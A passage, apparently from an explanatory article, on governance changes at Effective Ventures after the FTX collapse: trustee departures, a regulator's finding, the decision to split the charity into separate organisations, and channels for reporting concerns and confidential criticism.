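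Every trustee on both boards has left since the collapse. Robinson counts this among the reforms, but *We need an independent investigation* objects that one of them, Becca Kagan, resigned because she thought there had been too little reform. The UK's charity regulator found no evidence that the charity had mishandled conflicts of interest over FTX's money.

In late 2023 Effective Ventures' boards decided to close the charity and turn its projects into separate organisations, which Robinson expected to take up to two years. A scandal at one project will no longer put the others' money at risk. But each organisation now sets its own rules for checking donors and board members, and Robinson expected some to copy the charity's policies and others to rewrite them.

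The community health team was still taking reports in August 2026, according to a copy of its *Community Health Team* page from that month. The team asks people to get in touch even about small things that may not justify any action. In grantmaking, the newest channel for confidential criticism is the panel that Survival and Flourishing Corp began consulting in 2026.
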